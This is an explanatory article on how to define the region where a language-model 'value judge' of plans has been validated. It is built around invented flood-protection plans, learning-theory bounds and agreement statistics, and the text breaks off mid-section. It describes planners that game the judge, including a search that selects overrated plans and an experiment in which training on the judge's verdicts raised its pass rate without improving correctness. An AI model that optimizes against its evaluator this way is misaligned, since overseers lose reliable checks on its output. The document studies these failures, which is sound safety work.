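# What counts as the validated region of a language-model value judge

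## What is a language-model value judge, and why does it matter where it was checked?

A language-model value judge is a language model used to predict whether people would approve of a proposed plan after careful reflection. A plan here means a description of a course of action and its expected outcome. Developers use the judge mostly to save time, since informed people can take hours to evaluate a plan carefully and the model takes seconds. They therefore compare its verdicts with those of careful human evaluators on some plans, then rely on it for others.

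Whether people may rely on the judge for plans they didn't check depends on how those plans relate to the ones they did. The "validated region" is the set of plans, or distributions of plans, for which the human check supports relying on the judge. There are several rival precise definitions of this region, and they don't all include the same plans.

### What the judge reads and returns

The general technique is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version in which a developer gives an existing language model a user's question, two candidate answers and instructions on how to judge them. The model writes a short explanation, then gives the letter of the better answer or a third letter for a tie. Other judges give each answer a numerical score on its own, and the developer can set a threshold for accepting or rejecting it.

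Some existing judges read plans. The one in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) receives the user's goal, the tools available at the time and the initial written plan. It must not use any information about what happened afterwards, because its task is to grade the plan as a strategy at the moment of writing. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) prompts Claude Opus 4.5 to act as an expert critic of 1,000-word experiment plans in AI alignment research, drawing on general research taste as well as the soundness of the design.

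Neither of these is quite a value judge, since one grades strategy and the other research taste. A value judge gets the same sort of input but is asked whether people would want this done if they understood it and had thought it over.

### The approval it predicts

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines indirect normativity as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down. The hope is that people can describe a good way to find out what is good even when they can't list everything that is good.

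Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early and ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition". He then extends the idea to what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He calls the extent of the extrapolation "distance". Fred would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once somebody explained it, but a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him as he is today.

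In Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh mostly doesn't rate actions himself. Given a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, the page suggests asking it what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good action *a* is on a scale from 0 to 1. That question is very nearly a prompt for a value judge. A companion page, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, defines the same target as the extent to which the operator would consider the action good "upon reflection". In March 2023, Leike published a proposal in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* for "importing society's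 values", whose subtitle refers to building towards coherent extrapolated volition with language models.

The judge has to imagine some amount of reflection, and Christiano chose a few hours because longer deliberation might change the person who deliberates. Someone who thought about a question for an extremely long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they live in a simulation. A few hours of thought is close enough to ordinary life that the answer should stay recognizable. A panel of real people can also spend a few hours on a plan, whereas nobody can run the longer kinds of reflection and compare the results. The panel's verdict is still a stand-in for the idealized approval, which no one ever observes.

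A poorly chosen rating scale can also reward dangerous risks. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives full marks to the action that turns out to be best and zero to everything else, Arthur maximizes his expected rating by driving across. Arbital suggests that Hugh either rate the action on what Arthur knew when he took it, or penalize a collapse far more than needless caution. The first fix does the same thing as hiding the execution from the plan-quality judge above. The second is harder to apply to a judge that only accepts or rejects, because a wrong "accept" then counts the same whether the plan was slightly wasteful or ruinous.

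A learned model has to take the human evaluator's place because no one can hire enough people to evaluate all the plans an advanced AI might consider. The 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* estimates that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans per second, or millions a year, and that a useful amount of work by advanced AI might involve billions or trillions of such evaluations. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is a training scheme that the post rejects.) The post then raises a problem common to any substitute, which is what happens when its judgments diverge from those of the human it replaced.

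### Scoring a plan and steering by the score

A value judge can evaluate a finished plan, or a planner (the system that proposes plans) can use the judge's scores to choose which plan to propose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the two usual ways of using the scores for this choice. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner itself so that high-scoring plans become more likely.

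The same judge, with the same flaws, can score finished plans or guide a search for new ones, but plans reach it differently in the two uses. A finished plan was written without regard to the score, so the judge errs about as often as people happen to write plans it misreads. A search guided by the score selects plans because they score high. A plan can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so the search collects both kinds.

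This happens even if the judge has no bias on average. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are truly worth 10 dollars each, and their estimates have random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth minus 20 dollars each, and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is right on average, but if you take the action with the highest estimate, you will pick one of the bad five roughly nine times in ten, because at least one of their five estimates is very likely to exceed about 12. Adding options makes the problem worse, especially options the judge understands poorly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also distinguishes a judge's bias from what an optimizer does once a developer attaches it to that judge.

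Scoring and searching can be a little hard to tell apart in practice. A town that asks the judge about one plan is scoring it, but a consultant who rewrites a rejected plan and resubmits it until it passes is running a search, even if no one describes it that way.

Picking the best answer to a prompt is also harder for a judge than agreeing with reference scores overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with stored reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But when the judge picked the best of each four, it captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have given over random choice. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers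 to the same prompt. Within a single prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. The answers came from fixed models, so this shortfall appeared before any planner had adapted to the judge.

Steering by a judge can improve plans. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a language model to grade its output against rubrics. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the untrained model's in 70% of annotations, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten. Showing this improvement required a new round of human evaluation on the trained model's plans.

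### Goodhart's law and covariate shift

Two older ideas describe what steering does to a judge's track record. The first is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a regulator requires banks to hold 3% capital reserves under an exact definition, accountants will learn to satisfy the definition, and the figure will become a less reliable sign of which banks are sound.

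Optimizing a proxy can still give good results, although people sometimes read Goodhart's law as saying that it must end in disaster. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with an example in which the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation. Picking the highest proxy score is then still the best available strategy, and the true value will probably be high, though less high than the score suggests. In the worse case, called overoptimization, pushing the proxy up strictly lowers the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law. We can't tell from the law alone which of the two cases a given judge will show.

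In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ demographically, while the relation between symptoms and disease is the same in both. A diagnostic tool can then have different error rates at the two hospitals. For a value judge, the inputs are plans and the right answer is the careful human verdict, so a change in people's verdict on a given plan is not covariate shift.

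The hospitals differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. With steering, the judge is itself the cause of the shift, a situation that *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) treats formally. The identity it uses is a standard one, and in the terms of this subject it reads

$$\text{error rate under the new planner} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{validation}}\big[\,w(x)\cdot \text{err}(x)\,\big]$$

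where $\text{err}(x)$ is 1 if the judge gets plan $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $w(x)$ is the density ratio: how many times more likely the new planner is to produce $x$ than the process that supplied the checked plans. The judge's errors sit where they always sat, and only the weights move. The identity also needs the checked process to have had *some* chance of producing every plan that the new planner might write.

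An experiment on school mathematics illustrates both ideas. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on their own accept-or-reject verdicts about their answers, and kept an answer key hidden from the judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. Zhou also used a frozen copy of the judge from before training to grade wrong answers produced before and after training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. Since the judge and the answer key were fixed, the difference must come from the answers. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the key instead, the inflation didn't appear.

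This setting is harsh because Zhou suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to around 0.1. Correctness in arithmetic is also very different from human approval, so the numbers shouldn't carry over to value judges, though the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to arithmetic.

### An invented example: the flood plans

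In an invented example, a river town uses a value judge to accept or reject flood-protection plans. The judge scores each plan and accepts those that score above a fixed threshold.

Before relying on the judge, the town checks it on 1,000 plans from a planning system called the reference planner. A panel studies each plan carefully and gives a verdict, and the judge gives its own verdict without seeing the panel's. The plans and their paired verdicts are the validation set, and the probability distribution from which the reference planner drew the plans is the validation distribution. The judge and the panel disagree on 20 plans, an error rate of 2%.

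The 2% is a useful estimate of the judge's error rate on further plans drawn the same way from the reference planner, though sampling error puts the true rate anywhere between about 1.3% and 3.1%. If the town buys a new planner, and the kinds of plan the judge misreads are three times as common in its output, the error rate becomes 6% by the identity above, even though the judge, the panel and people's opinions of each plan haven't changed. The 2% also may not hold if the town keeps the old planner but draws a hundred plans and builds the one with the top score, or if it trains a planner on the judge's verdicts for a month. Nor may it hold for a proposal to move the whole town uphill, because the reference planner never suggested this and the validation set contains no similar plan.

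In each case the town can still truthfully report that its judge agreed with careful human evaluators 98% of the time. For which other plans is the 2% disagreement rate informative?

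## What could "validated region" mean?

The flood town's 1,000 checked plans can support at least five claims about plans that nobody checked. One could call any of them a claim about the validated region, and a plan can fall inside the region under one claim and outside it under another.

Let $x$ be a plan, $J(x)$ the judge's verdict on it and $y(x)$ the careful human verdict. Both verdicts are either "accept" or "reject". As before, $\text{err}(x)$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. $S$ is the validation set, $P$ is the validation distribution, and $Q$ is the distribution of plans from some new planner.

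### A certificate for a distribution

The most modest definition takes the region to be a distribution of plans. The judge is validated on $P$ at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\text{err}(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

and the validation set gives us high confidence that this inequality is true. This is the usual setting of learning theory, which, as Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes, typically evaluates a learner on fresh samples from the distribution it trained on. The flood town has a certificate of this sort, with $\varepsilon$ at about 3.1%.

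The certificate is valid as long as the town draws its plans independently from $P$ and doesn't change the judge while checking it. It requires no assumptions about how the judge works or why people approve of plans.

However, the certificate gives no information about any particular plan. Suppose that one in a thousand of the reference planner's plans depends on a dam in a neighbouring country, and that the judge misreads all of these dam plans. A sample of 1,000 plans will contain none of them about 37% of the time. Even if the judge makes no errors on 1,000 plans, that only rules out error rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. These limits matter little while plans keep coming from $P$, because dam plans stay rare. But if a search starts to favour dam plans, the certificate fails unless someone can bound how much more common any plan has become. The density-ratio bounds discussed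 later serve this purpose.

### A support set

A town with one proposal on the table wants to know about that proposal. It might call a plan validated if the panel has checked many similar ones. Given a distance $d$ between plans, a radius $r$ and a minimum count $k$, the support set is

$$\text{Supp}(S) = \{x : \text{at least } k \text{ plans } s \in S \text{ have } d(x,s) \le r\}.$$

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) motivates this kind of rule. A model should be able to abstain in regions where its training samples carry too little information, but it shouldn't abstain often on the training distribution, since a model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless.

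The formula only counts nearby plans, so it would include a plan in the validated region even if the judge had been wrong about every one of its neighbours. A sensible version also requires a low error rate among those neighbours. This version assumes that the judge errs at similar rates on similar plans, and whether that holds depends heavily on how distance is measured. For example, two flood plans can differ by a single word that determines whether the farmers downstream have to agree. A later section covers ways to measure distance.

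One can also define support relative to a new planner. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, divide the input space into regions and reject a region $R$ when $P(R) \le \varepsilon\, Q(R)$, where $P$ is the old distribution and $Q$ is the new one. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the rule rejects a region that holds a fifth of the new plans and one in 10,000 of the old ones. Together, the rejected regions never hold more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the old distribution.

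A region that holds one in 10,000 of both the old and the new plans still counts as validated, even though 1,000 checked plans probably include none from it. This is fine if the goal is a low average error, because mistakes there can affect only about one new plan in 10,000. But it doesn't justify trusting the judge on a plan from that region.

### An agreement set

The next definition is easiest to see in one dimension. In an invented example, flood plans differ only in cost, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The panel has studied two plans, accepting the one at 0.3 and rejecting the one at 0.6.

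Suppose first that people accept every plan below some threshold and reject every plan above it. The threshold must then lie between 0.3 and 0.6, so we can infer from the two verdicts that people accept every plan up to 0.3 and reject every plan from 0.6 up, which together cover 70% of the scale.

But people might distrust a cheap flood plan as much as an extravagant one. If the accepted plans can form any interval, that interval must contain 0.3 and end before 0.6, but it could begin anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The plan at 0.3 and those from 0.6 up are still settled, but plans cheaper than 0.3 no longer are. If acceptances can follow any pattern, only the two plans that the panel read are settled.

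The verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the region depends on assumptions as well as data. A planner that looks for cheap plans will search below 0.3, where the answer depends entirely on which assumption is right. The assumption also determines how much new data helps. If the panel also accepts a plan at 0.1, that adds every plan from 0.1 to 0.3 to the region under the interval assumption, nothing under the threshold assumption, and only the plan at 0.1 if any pattern is possible.

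Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, treat the general case. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of candidate rules for how people judge plans. The "version space" contains the candidates that match every human verdict so far, and the agreement set contains the plans on which all of those candidates give the same answer:

$$\mathcal{H}_0(S) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h(s) = y(s) \text{ for all } s \in S\}$$

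$$\text{Agree}(S) = \{x : h(x) = h'(x) \text{ for all } h, h' \in \mathcal{H}_0(S)\}$$

A "reliable" learner either abstains or gives an answer that is certain to be correct, provided the true rule is in $\mathcal{H}$. Balcan and colleagues show that such a learner can answer everywhere in the agreement set and nowhere else. If the true rule is in $\mathcal{H}$, it is also in the version space, so any answer all its members agree on is correct. If two members disagree about a plan, either could be the true rule, and the data don't determine which.

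This argument doesn't depend on where the plan came from. The guarantee holds for each plan separately, even if the planner changes completely. Balcan and colleagues point out that it can hold even when the old and new distributions have no inputs in common, and standard measures of the distance between them are at their maximum.

The guarantee can still be irrelevant for a new planner if few of its plans fall inside the set. In the single-threshold case, suppose the validation plans are spread evenly over the cost scale and locate the threshold to within a small distance $r$ on either side. The unsettled stretch has width $2r$, so it contains a fraction $2r$ of the plans from another planner whose plans are evenly spread. If a planner instead spreads all its plans evenly within 0.05 of the threshold, the fraction is ten times larger. A consultant who trims rejected plans until they barely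 pass will produce plans close to the threshold like these.

The planner might also misdescribe a plan, so Balcan and colleagues have the learner report a radius with its verdict. The verdict is guaranteed to be right for the original input if the alteration was smaller than the radius. Under the threshold assumption, a plan described as costing 0.1 has a radius of 0.2, and one described as costing 0.28 has a radius of 0.02. This guarantee is stronger than stability under rewording, because a judge that accepts every plan is perfectly stable even when its verdicts are wrong.

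Real panels are noisy, so perhaps no simple rule matches all their verdicts. The natural fix is to keep every candidate that gets at most a fraction $\nu$ of the validation plans wrong, and require them all to agree. The agreement set then shrinks, sometimes drastically. In the two-plan example, allowing one mistake lets the threshold lie anywhere on the scale, so the candidates no longer all agree on any plan.

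For the flood judge, $\nu$ would have to be at least 2% for the judge to count as a candidate. Choosing $\mathcal{H}$ is harder, because it has to include the way people really judge plans but exclude rules that match the panel on the 1,000 checked plans and do something arbitrary elsewhere. It's not clear how anyone would write down such a set for human approval.

### Agreement without a true rule

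Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, also defines validity by agreement between models, but doesn't assume that one of them is true. Steiner thinks of a person as a physical system that an observer can model in many ways. One model divides your day into activities like dancing and taking the bus. Another describes short-term sensations, like the taste of sugar. An observer can use either to attribute preferences to you, and Steiner thinks no further fact makes one of them the true model of you.

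The "domain of validity" of a preference is then the range of situations where the reasonable models that include it more or less agree. Steiner doesn't give a formula, but one way to write it, for models $m_1, \dots, m_k$ that each assign a value to a plan, is

$$\{x : \max_i m_i(x) - \min_i m_i(x) \le \tau\}.$$

The models have to agree about what people want. Two models can predict the same behaviour in every situation but attribute conflicting preferences to people in some of them, and Steiner places those situations outside the domain.

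This changes how he reads Goodhart's law. In what he calls Absolute Goodhart, optimization drives a proxy away from people's True Values. In Relative Goodhart there are no True Values, and the problem is that optimizing one model makes it diverge from the others, especially those we find obvious when we reason in words. An advantage of the relative version is that we can access everything we need to compare.

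To illustrate the temptation to leave the domain, Steiner imagines ten models of somebody's taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so anyone who averages the ratings will order the meal. Steiner would rather put more weight on the pessimistic models, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree, because he has a "meta-preference" about how others model him. He doesn't want a machine to act on one model's prediction of bliss when other reasonable models of him return only confusion.

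As Steiner says, the argument works only if there is no single true model of human values. If there were one and we just didn't know which it was, he thinks we should update on the evidence and average the models, weighted by their probability. On that view, the meal could be a good bet.

Other work arrives at pessimism without this premise. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealized agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, and may hand a decision to a human mentor. Given an assumption about its models, the agent causes no "unprecedented events", with probability $1-\delta$, if it is sufficiently pessimistic. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about a true objective, and has the agent avoid risks in settings the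 designer didn't have in mind. So you can believe in a true objective and still be pessimistic, if you care more about avoiding disasters than about the average. Steiner's premise matters for people who would otherwise maximize the average and want to know what is wrong with ordering the meal.

His domain also depends on which models count as reasonable, just as the agreement set depends on $\mathcal{H}$, and he accepts that some such starting choice remains. Staying inside the domain is impossible when every available option lies outside it, which could happen often if people want AI systems to invent new technologies.

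### A tested batch

Suppose the town buys a new planner and receives 1,000 plans from it, with no human verdicts attached. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define an algorithm for this situation. It takes the labelled validation set and the unlabelled new plans. It then either rejects the new batch, or accepts it and returns a classifier $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, two conditions must hold:

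- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, then $\Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \ne y(x)] \le \varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if $Q = P$, the algorithm accepts.

Without the completeness condition, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything. There are no assumptions about $Q$, so it could even come from a planner trained to exploit the judge. Under this definition, the validated region is the set of distributions whose samples pass the test.

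A test can guarantee something about the new labels without using them. One method uses the agreement set. In the cost example with a single threshold, a classifier whose threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.6 can only be wrong on plans with costs in that range, so the algorithm counts how many new plans have such costs. If 5 in 1,000 do, the error rate is at most about 0.5%, give or take sampling error. If 300 in 1,000 do, the algorithm rejects the batch. Another method compares averages, such as how often the old and new plans include a levee, and how often they include both a levee and a wetland. If enough of these averages match, a simple polynomial that fits the verdicts on the old plans will also fit the verdicts on the new ones.

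So far this assumes that some rule in the class $\mathcal{F}$ under consideration fits the old and new verdicts perfectly. When none does, the guarantee has to include the term

$$\lambda = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\text{err}_P(f) + \text{err}_Q(f)\big],$$

the smallest total of old and new error that any single rule can achieve. For example, suppose the old plans spread their costs over the whole town, and people accept them up to a cost of 0.5. The new plans charge everything to one street, and people accept them only up to 0.4. The algorithm sees only the total costs, which follow the same distribution in both batches, with a tenth of the plans between 0.4 and 0.5. Completeness then requires it to accept. A threshold of 0.5 is wrong about a tenth of the new plans, a threshold of 0.4 is wrong about a tenth of the old ones, and $\lambda$ is 10%.

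Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error on the order of $\lambda$. Stavropoulos points out that estimating $\lambda$ in general requires labels from the new distribution, so the town would have to send some of the new plans to the panel.

The framework returns its own classifier, whereas the town would like to keep its judge. An older bound, which Stavropoulos also discusses, applies to any fixed $J$:

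$$\text{err}_Q(J) \le \text{err}_P(J) + \lambda + \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\Pr_Q[J \ne f] - \Pr_P[J \ne f]\big)$$

To see why, let $f^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. If the judge is wrong about a new plan, either it differs from $f^*$ or $f^*$ is wrong too. The last term limits how much more often the judge differs from $f^*$ on new plans than on old ones. On the old plans, the two can differ only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the judge's error on old plans is 2% and the last term is 3%, its error on new plans is at most 5% plus $\lambda$. The town could estimate everything here except $\lambda$ from the data it has.

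The standard guarantee for imperfect rules allows three times the best achievable error even when nothing has shifted, so if the best achievable error is 2%, it allows 6%. Stavropoulos introduces a stricter benchmark, shift multiaccuracy, partly to remove this slack. Completeness only covers the case where $Q$ exactly equals $P$, which no new planner will satisfy. Researchers therefore study "tolerant" versions, which must also accept when the two distributions are close.

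An algorithm may instead reject plans one at a time, as in PQ learning. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that PQ learning requires few errors on $Q$ and few rejections on $P$. Few rejections on $Q$ would be better, but this is impossible in general because $P$ and $Q$ may be very different. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that rejecting batches and rejecting single inputs are computationally equivalent if we assume nothing about the distributions.

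Noise hurts here as well. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give what they describe as the sharpest known bound on errors among accepted new inputs. If the algorithm may reject at most a fraction $\eta$ of the old inputs, the bound includes the term

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\big(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \min_{f} \text{err}_P(f)\big),$$

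where $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ is the part of $\lambda$ that comes from the old distribution. If the best rule gets 2% of the old plans wrong, both quantities in the brackets are at least 2%. With $\eta$ at 5%, the bound is then at least 80%, which is useless.

The existing efficient algorithms handle simple classes, such as linear separators and decision trees, under strong assumptions about $P$. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends them to numerical scores and small neural networks, which is still very far from a language model reading flood plans. For now, the definition is more useful as a statement of what a test should deliver than as a test the town could run.

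### A declared domain

Steiner also mentions a simpler kind of domain of validity, in which a model comes with its limits attached. Newtonian mechanics might come with a disclaimer reading "not valid above 0.1 c", a tenth of the speed of light. Formally, a declared domain is

$$D = \{x : g_1(x) \le c_1, \dots, g_m(x) \le c_m\},$$

where the $g_i$ are features that anyone can check. The flood judge might come with a statement that it is for plans costing less than 40 million euros in which no household has to move.

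The analogy with physics makes the judge's limits seem somewhat better understood than they are. Physicists can work out where Newtonian mechanics fails because they have a better theory. They can calculate, for example, that the Newtonian value for momentum is off by about half a percent at a tenth of the speed of light. Developers of a value judge have no better theory of human approval, so they have to set the judge's limits from the errors they have seen and what they know about how they built it.

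That knowledge is useful because the validation set doesn't contain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that designers have particular scenarios in mind when they write an objective. If the developers never thought about moving households when they wrote the judge's instructions, they can tell a town, which can take this into account without seeing any data.

A declared domain is also easy to use, since a clerk can check a plan against it in a minute and a developer can forbid a planner to leave it. But nothing in the formula connects $D$ to an error rate, and a developer could declare any limits at all. The later discussion of open-ended plans covers whether a declaration justifies a particular use of the judge.

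### Three flood plans

Three more invented plans show how the definitions differ. The first raises an ordinary levee by half a metre. The second combines a restored wetland, removable barriers in the old centre and payments to farmers who let their fields flood. Each measure appears in many of the checked plans, but no checked plan has all three. The third moves the whole town uphill. Most residents would refuse today, but after ten years on the hill most would be glad they moved and would no longer care about living by the river.

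The levee is inside the validated region on nearly any reading. If the reference planner wrote it, the distribution certificate covers it as one draw among many. It has many neighbours in the validation set, and it's hard to think of a plausible rule that fits the panel's verdicts on those neighbours but gives the opposite verdict on the levee. A batch that contains levees at the usual rate raises no alarm, and the declared limits allow levees.

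The combination is harder to place because it is close to many checked plans if the distance compares measures one by one, but isolated if the distance compares whole plans. The existing verdicts are enough to judge it if people accept a plan whenever they accept each of its measures, but not if the measures can interfere with each other. They might interfere here, since the wetland could need the same fields as the farmers. A batch test has the same ambiguity. A test that compares only how often each measure occurs could pass a batch full of these combinations, but one that also compares how often the three occur together would reject it. The plan meets the declared limits, although the developers may not have thought about combinations when they wrote them.

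The resettlement plan is outside the support set, and the certificate doesn't cover it either, because the reference planner would never have written it. The declared domain excludes it only because the developers happened to mention moving households. A batch test could well let it through if it were the only such plan among 1,000 ordinary ones. That result would be correct for a test of average error, since one wrong verdict adds only 0.1 percentage points, but a low average wouldn't protect a town that built that plan.

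More verdicts on levees wouldn't bring the resettlement into the agreement set, because two reasonable models of the residents can both fit everything they have said about levees. One model goes by what the residents want now, and the other by what they would want after the move. In Steiner's terms, the plan lies outside the domain of validity of the residents' preferences, and a single confident score from the judge would hide this.

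### Which definitions survive optimization

| Definition | Applies to | Main assumption | Does it survive optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution certificate | Distributions | Independent draws from $P$ and a fixed judge | No, unless the new planner stays close to $P$ |
| Support set | Single plans | The judge errs at similar rates on similar plans | Partly: a search can find misread plans near checked ones |
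| Agreement set | Single plans | The true rule is among the candidates or, for Steiner, the models are reasonable ones | Yes, but it may cover few of the new plans |
| Tested batch | Distributions | Some rule in a simple class fits old and new verdicts, so $\lambda$ is small | Yes, if the test uses the plans that the search selected |
| Declared domain | Single plans | The developers chose good limits | The limits stay put, but a search can find errors inside them |

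If a planner draws a hundred candidates and the town builds the one with the top score, the tested batch has to consist of top-scoring plans, each from a separate draw. A test on all the candidates covers the wrong distribution. A company that plans for hundreds of towns could collect enough top-scoring plans for the test, but a single town has only one.

The "yes" for the agreement set also depends on having the right candidates. Suppose the town assumes a single cost threshold, but people distrust very cheap plans. The mistake does little harm if the planner ignores cost, because it will rarely propose a plan that costs almost nothing. But a planner that minimizes cost will propose one every time, and the town will have a proof, based on a false assumption, that the plan is acceptable.

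## What does agreement with human evaluators show about a judge's verdicts?

Every definition above except the declared domain relies on comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. Developers usually report that comparison as a single figure, such as a correlation or the percentage of labels that match. The same figure can justify very different amounts of trust in the judge, even when people are fully able to assess the plans.

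### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate the values in advice that language models gave about dilemmas. In one dilemma, an athlete is about to break a world record when a rival collapses, and stopping to help means losing the record. GPT-4o scored the advice from 1 to 6 on each of the two conflicting values, here achievement and benevolence, according to how closely its author resembled someone who lives by that value. Three undergraduates rated a sample of 150 answers. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.748 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.760 among the students themselves.

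Zhang and colleagues conclude that their judge, which detects values in a text, is a reliable proxy for human assessment. A value judge predicts approval instead, but developers could validate it in the same way.

A little algebra shows how good a proxy it might be. Suppose each student's rating is the true score plus random noise, and different students' noise is independent. The correlation between two students, 0.760, is then the share of the variation in their ratings that comes from the true score. One student's correlation with the true score is the square root of that, about 0.87. If the judge's errors are also unrelated to the students', its correlation with the true score is

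$$\frac{0.748}{\sqrt{0.760}} \approx 0.86.$$

So the judge is about as accurate as one undergraduate. The average of all three students' ratings would do better, at about 0.95, because some of their noise would cancel. A judge that matches single raters may therefore still be much less accurate than a careful panel.

The assumption about errors could easily be wrong. If the students and the judge all overrate fluent, confident advice, that shared mistake raises the correlation between their ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with those of a second language model (0.804) than with the students'. This could be because both models are less noisy than undergraduates or because they make the same mistakes.

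The 150 answers came from six models, and Zhang and colleagues then used the judge on ten models. For the other four, they only compared its scores with the models' self-ratings on a questionnaire, which involves no human evaluators. In the previous section's terms, the students' ratings support a distribution certificate for the first six models only. That support is also weak for any single value. Each answer involves two of ten values, so the correlation for one value rests on about 30 answers on average.

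Correlation also doesn't reveal constant errors. If a judge adds one point to every score, its correlation with human scores stays the same. This doesn't matter in Zhang and colleagues' study, because they subtract each model's average score before comparing models. But a town that used this judge to accept every plan above a fixed score would accept worse plans than it meant to.

### High agreement when bad cases are rare

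Agreement on accept-or-reject verdicts is usually measured as the percentage of labels that match. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied code that language models write for tasks such as predicting which children will be referred again to a child-protection hotline. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge, among other things, whether each response described its own code accurately. On 105 responses from recent models, the judge's labels matched those of a human author on 102, or 97%. The judge labeled all 105 descriptions accurate, including the three that the author had labeled inaccurate.

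A rubber stamp reading "accurate" would have scored just as well. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the human each kept their own rate of "accurate" labels but assigned them independently. Since the judge always answered "accurate" and the author did so 97% of the time, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 97%, so kappa is zero.

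The judge may be able to recognize inaccuracies despite a kappa of zero. It matched the labels on 43 of 45 responses that Zhang and Coston picked because they were hard to score, for a kappa of 0.646. On older models, which described their code inaccurately more often, its kappa was at least 0.84 in all four groups that Zhang and Coston tested. The newer models' responses contained very few inaccuracies to catch. Even a judge that catches 60% of inaccuracies would miss three out of three about 6% of the time. Zhang and Coston looked at the individual disagreements as well as the statistics, and kept the judge.

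The flood town's 98% agreement has the same problem. Suppose the panel rejected 50 of the 1,000 plans. The judge's 20 errors could all be bad plans that it accepted, which would make it dangerous because it caught only 30 of the 50. Or they could all be good plans that it rejected, so that it caught every bad plan and was only slightly too strict.

The two judges differ in sensitivity, the share of acceptable plans that a judge accepts, and specificity, the share of unacceptable plans that it rejects. The dangerous judge has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%, while the fussy judge has 98% and 100%. On Zhang and Coston's 105 responses, the judge had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

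### Correcting an average for the judge's errors

With these two numbers, a developer can correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. The judge accepts some of the good plans and some of the bad ones, so

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$
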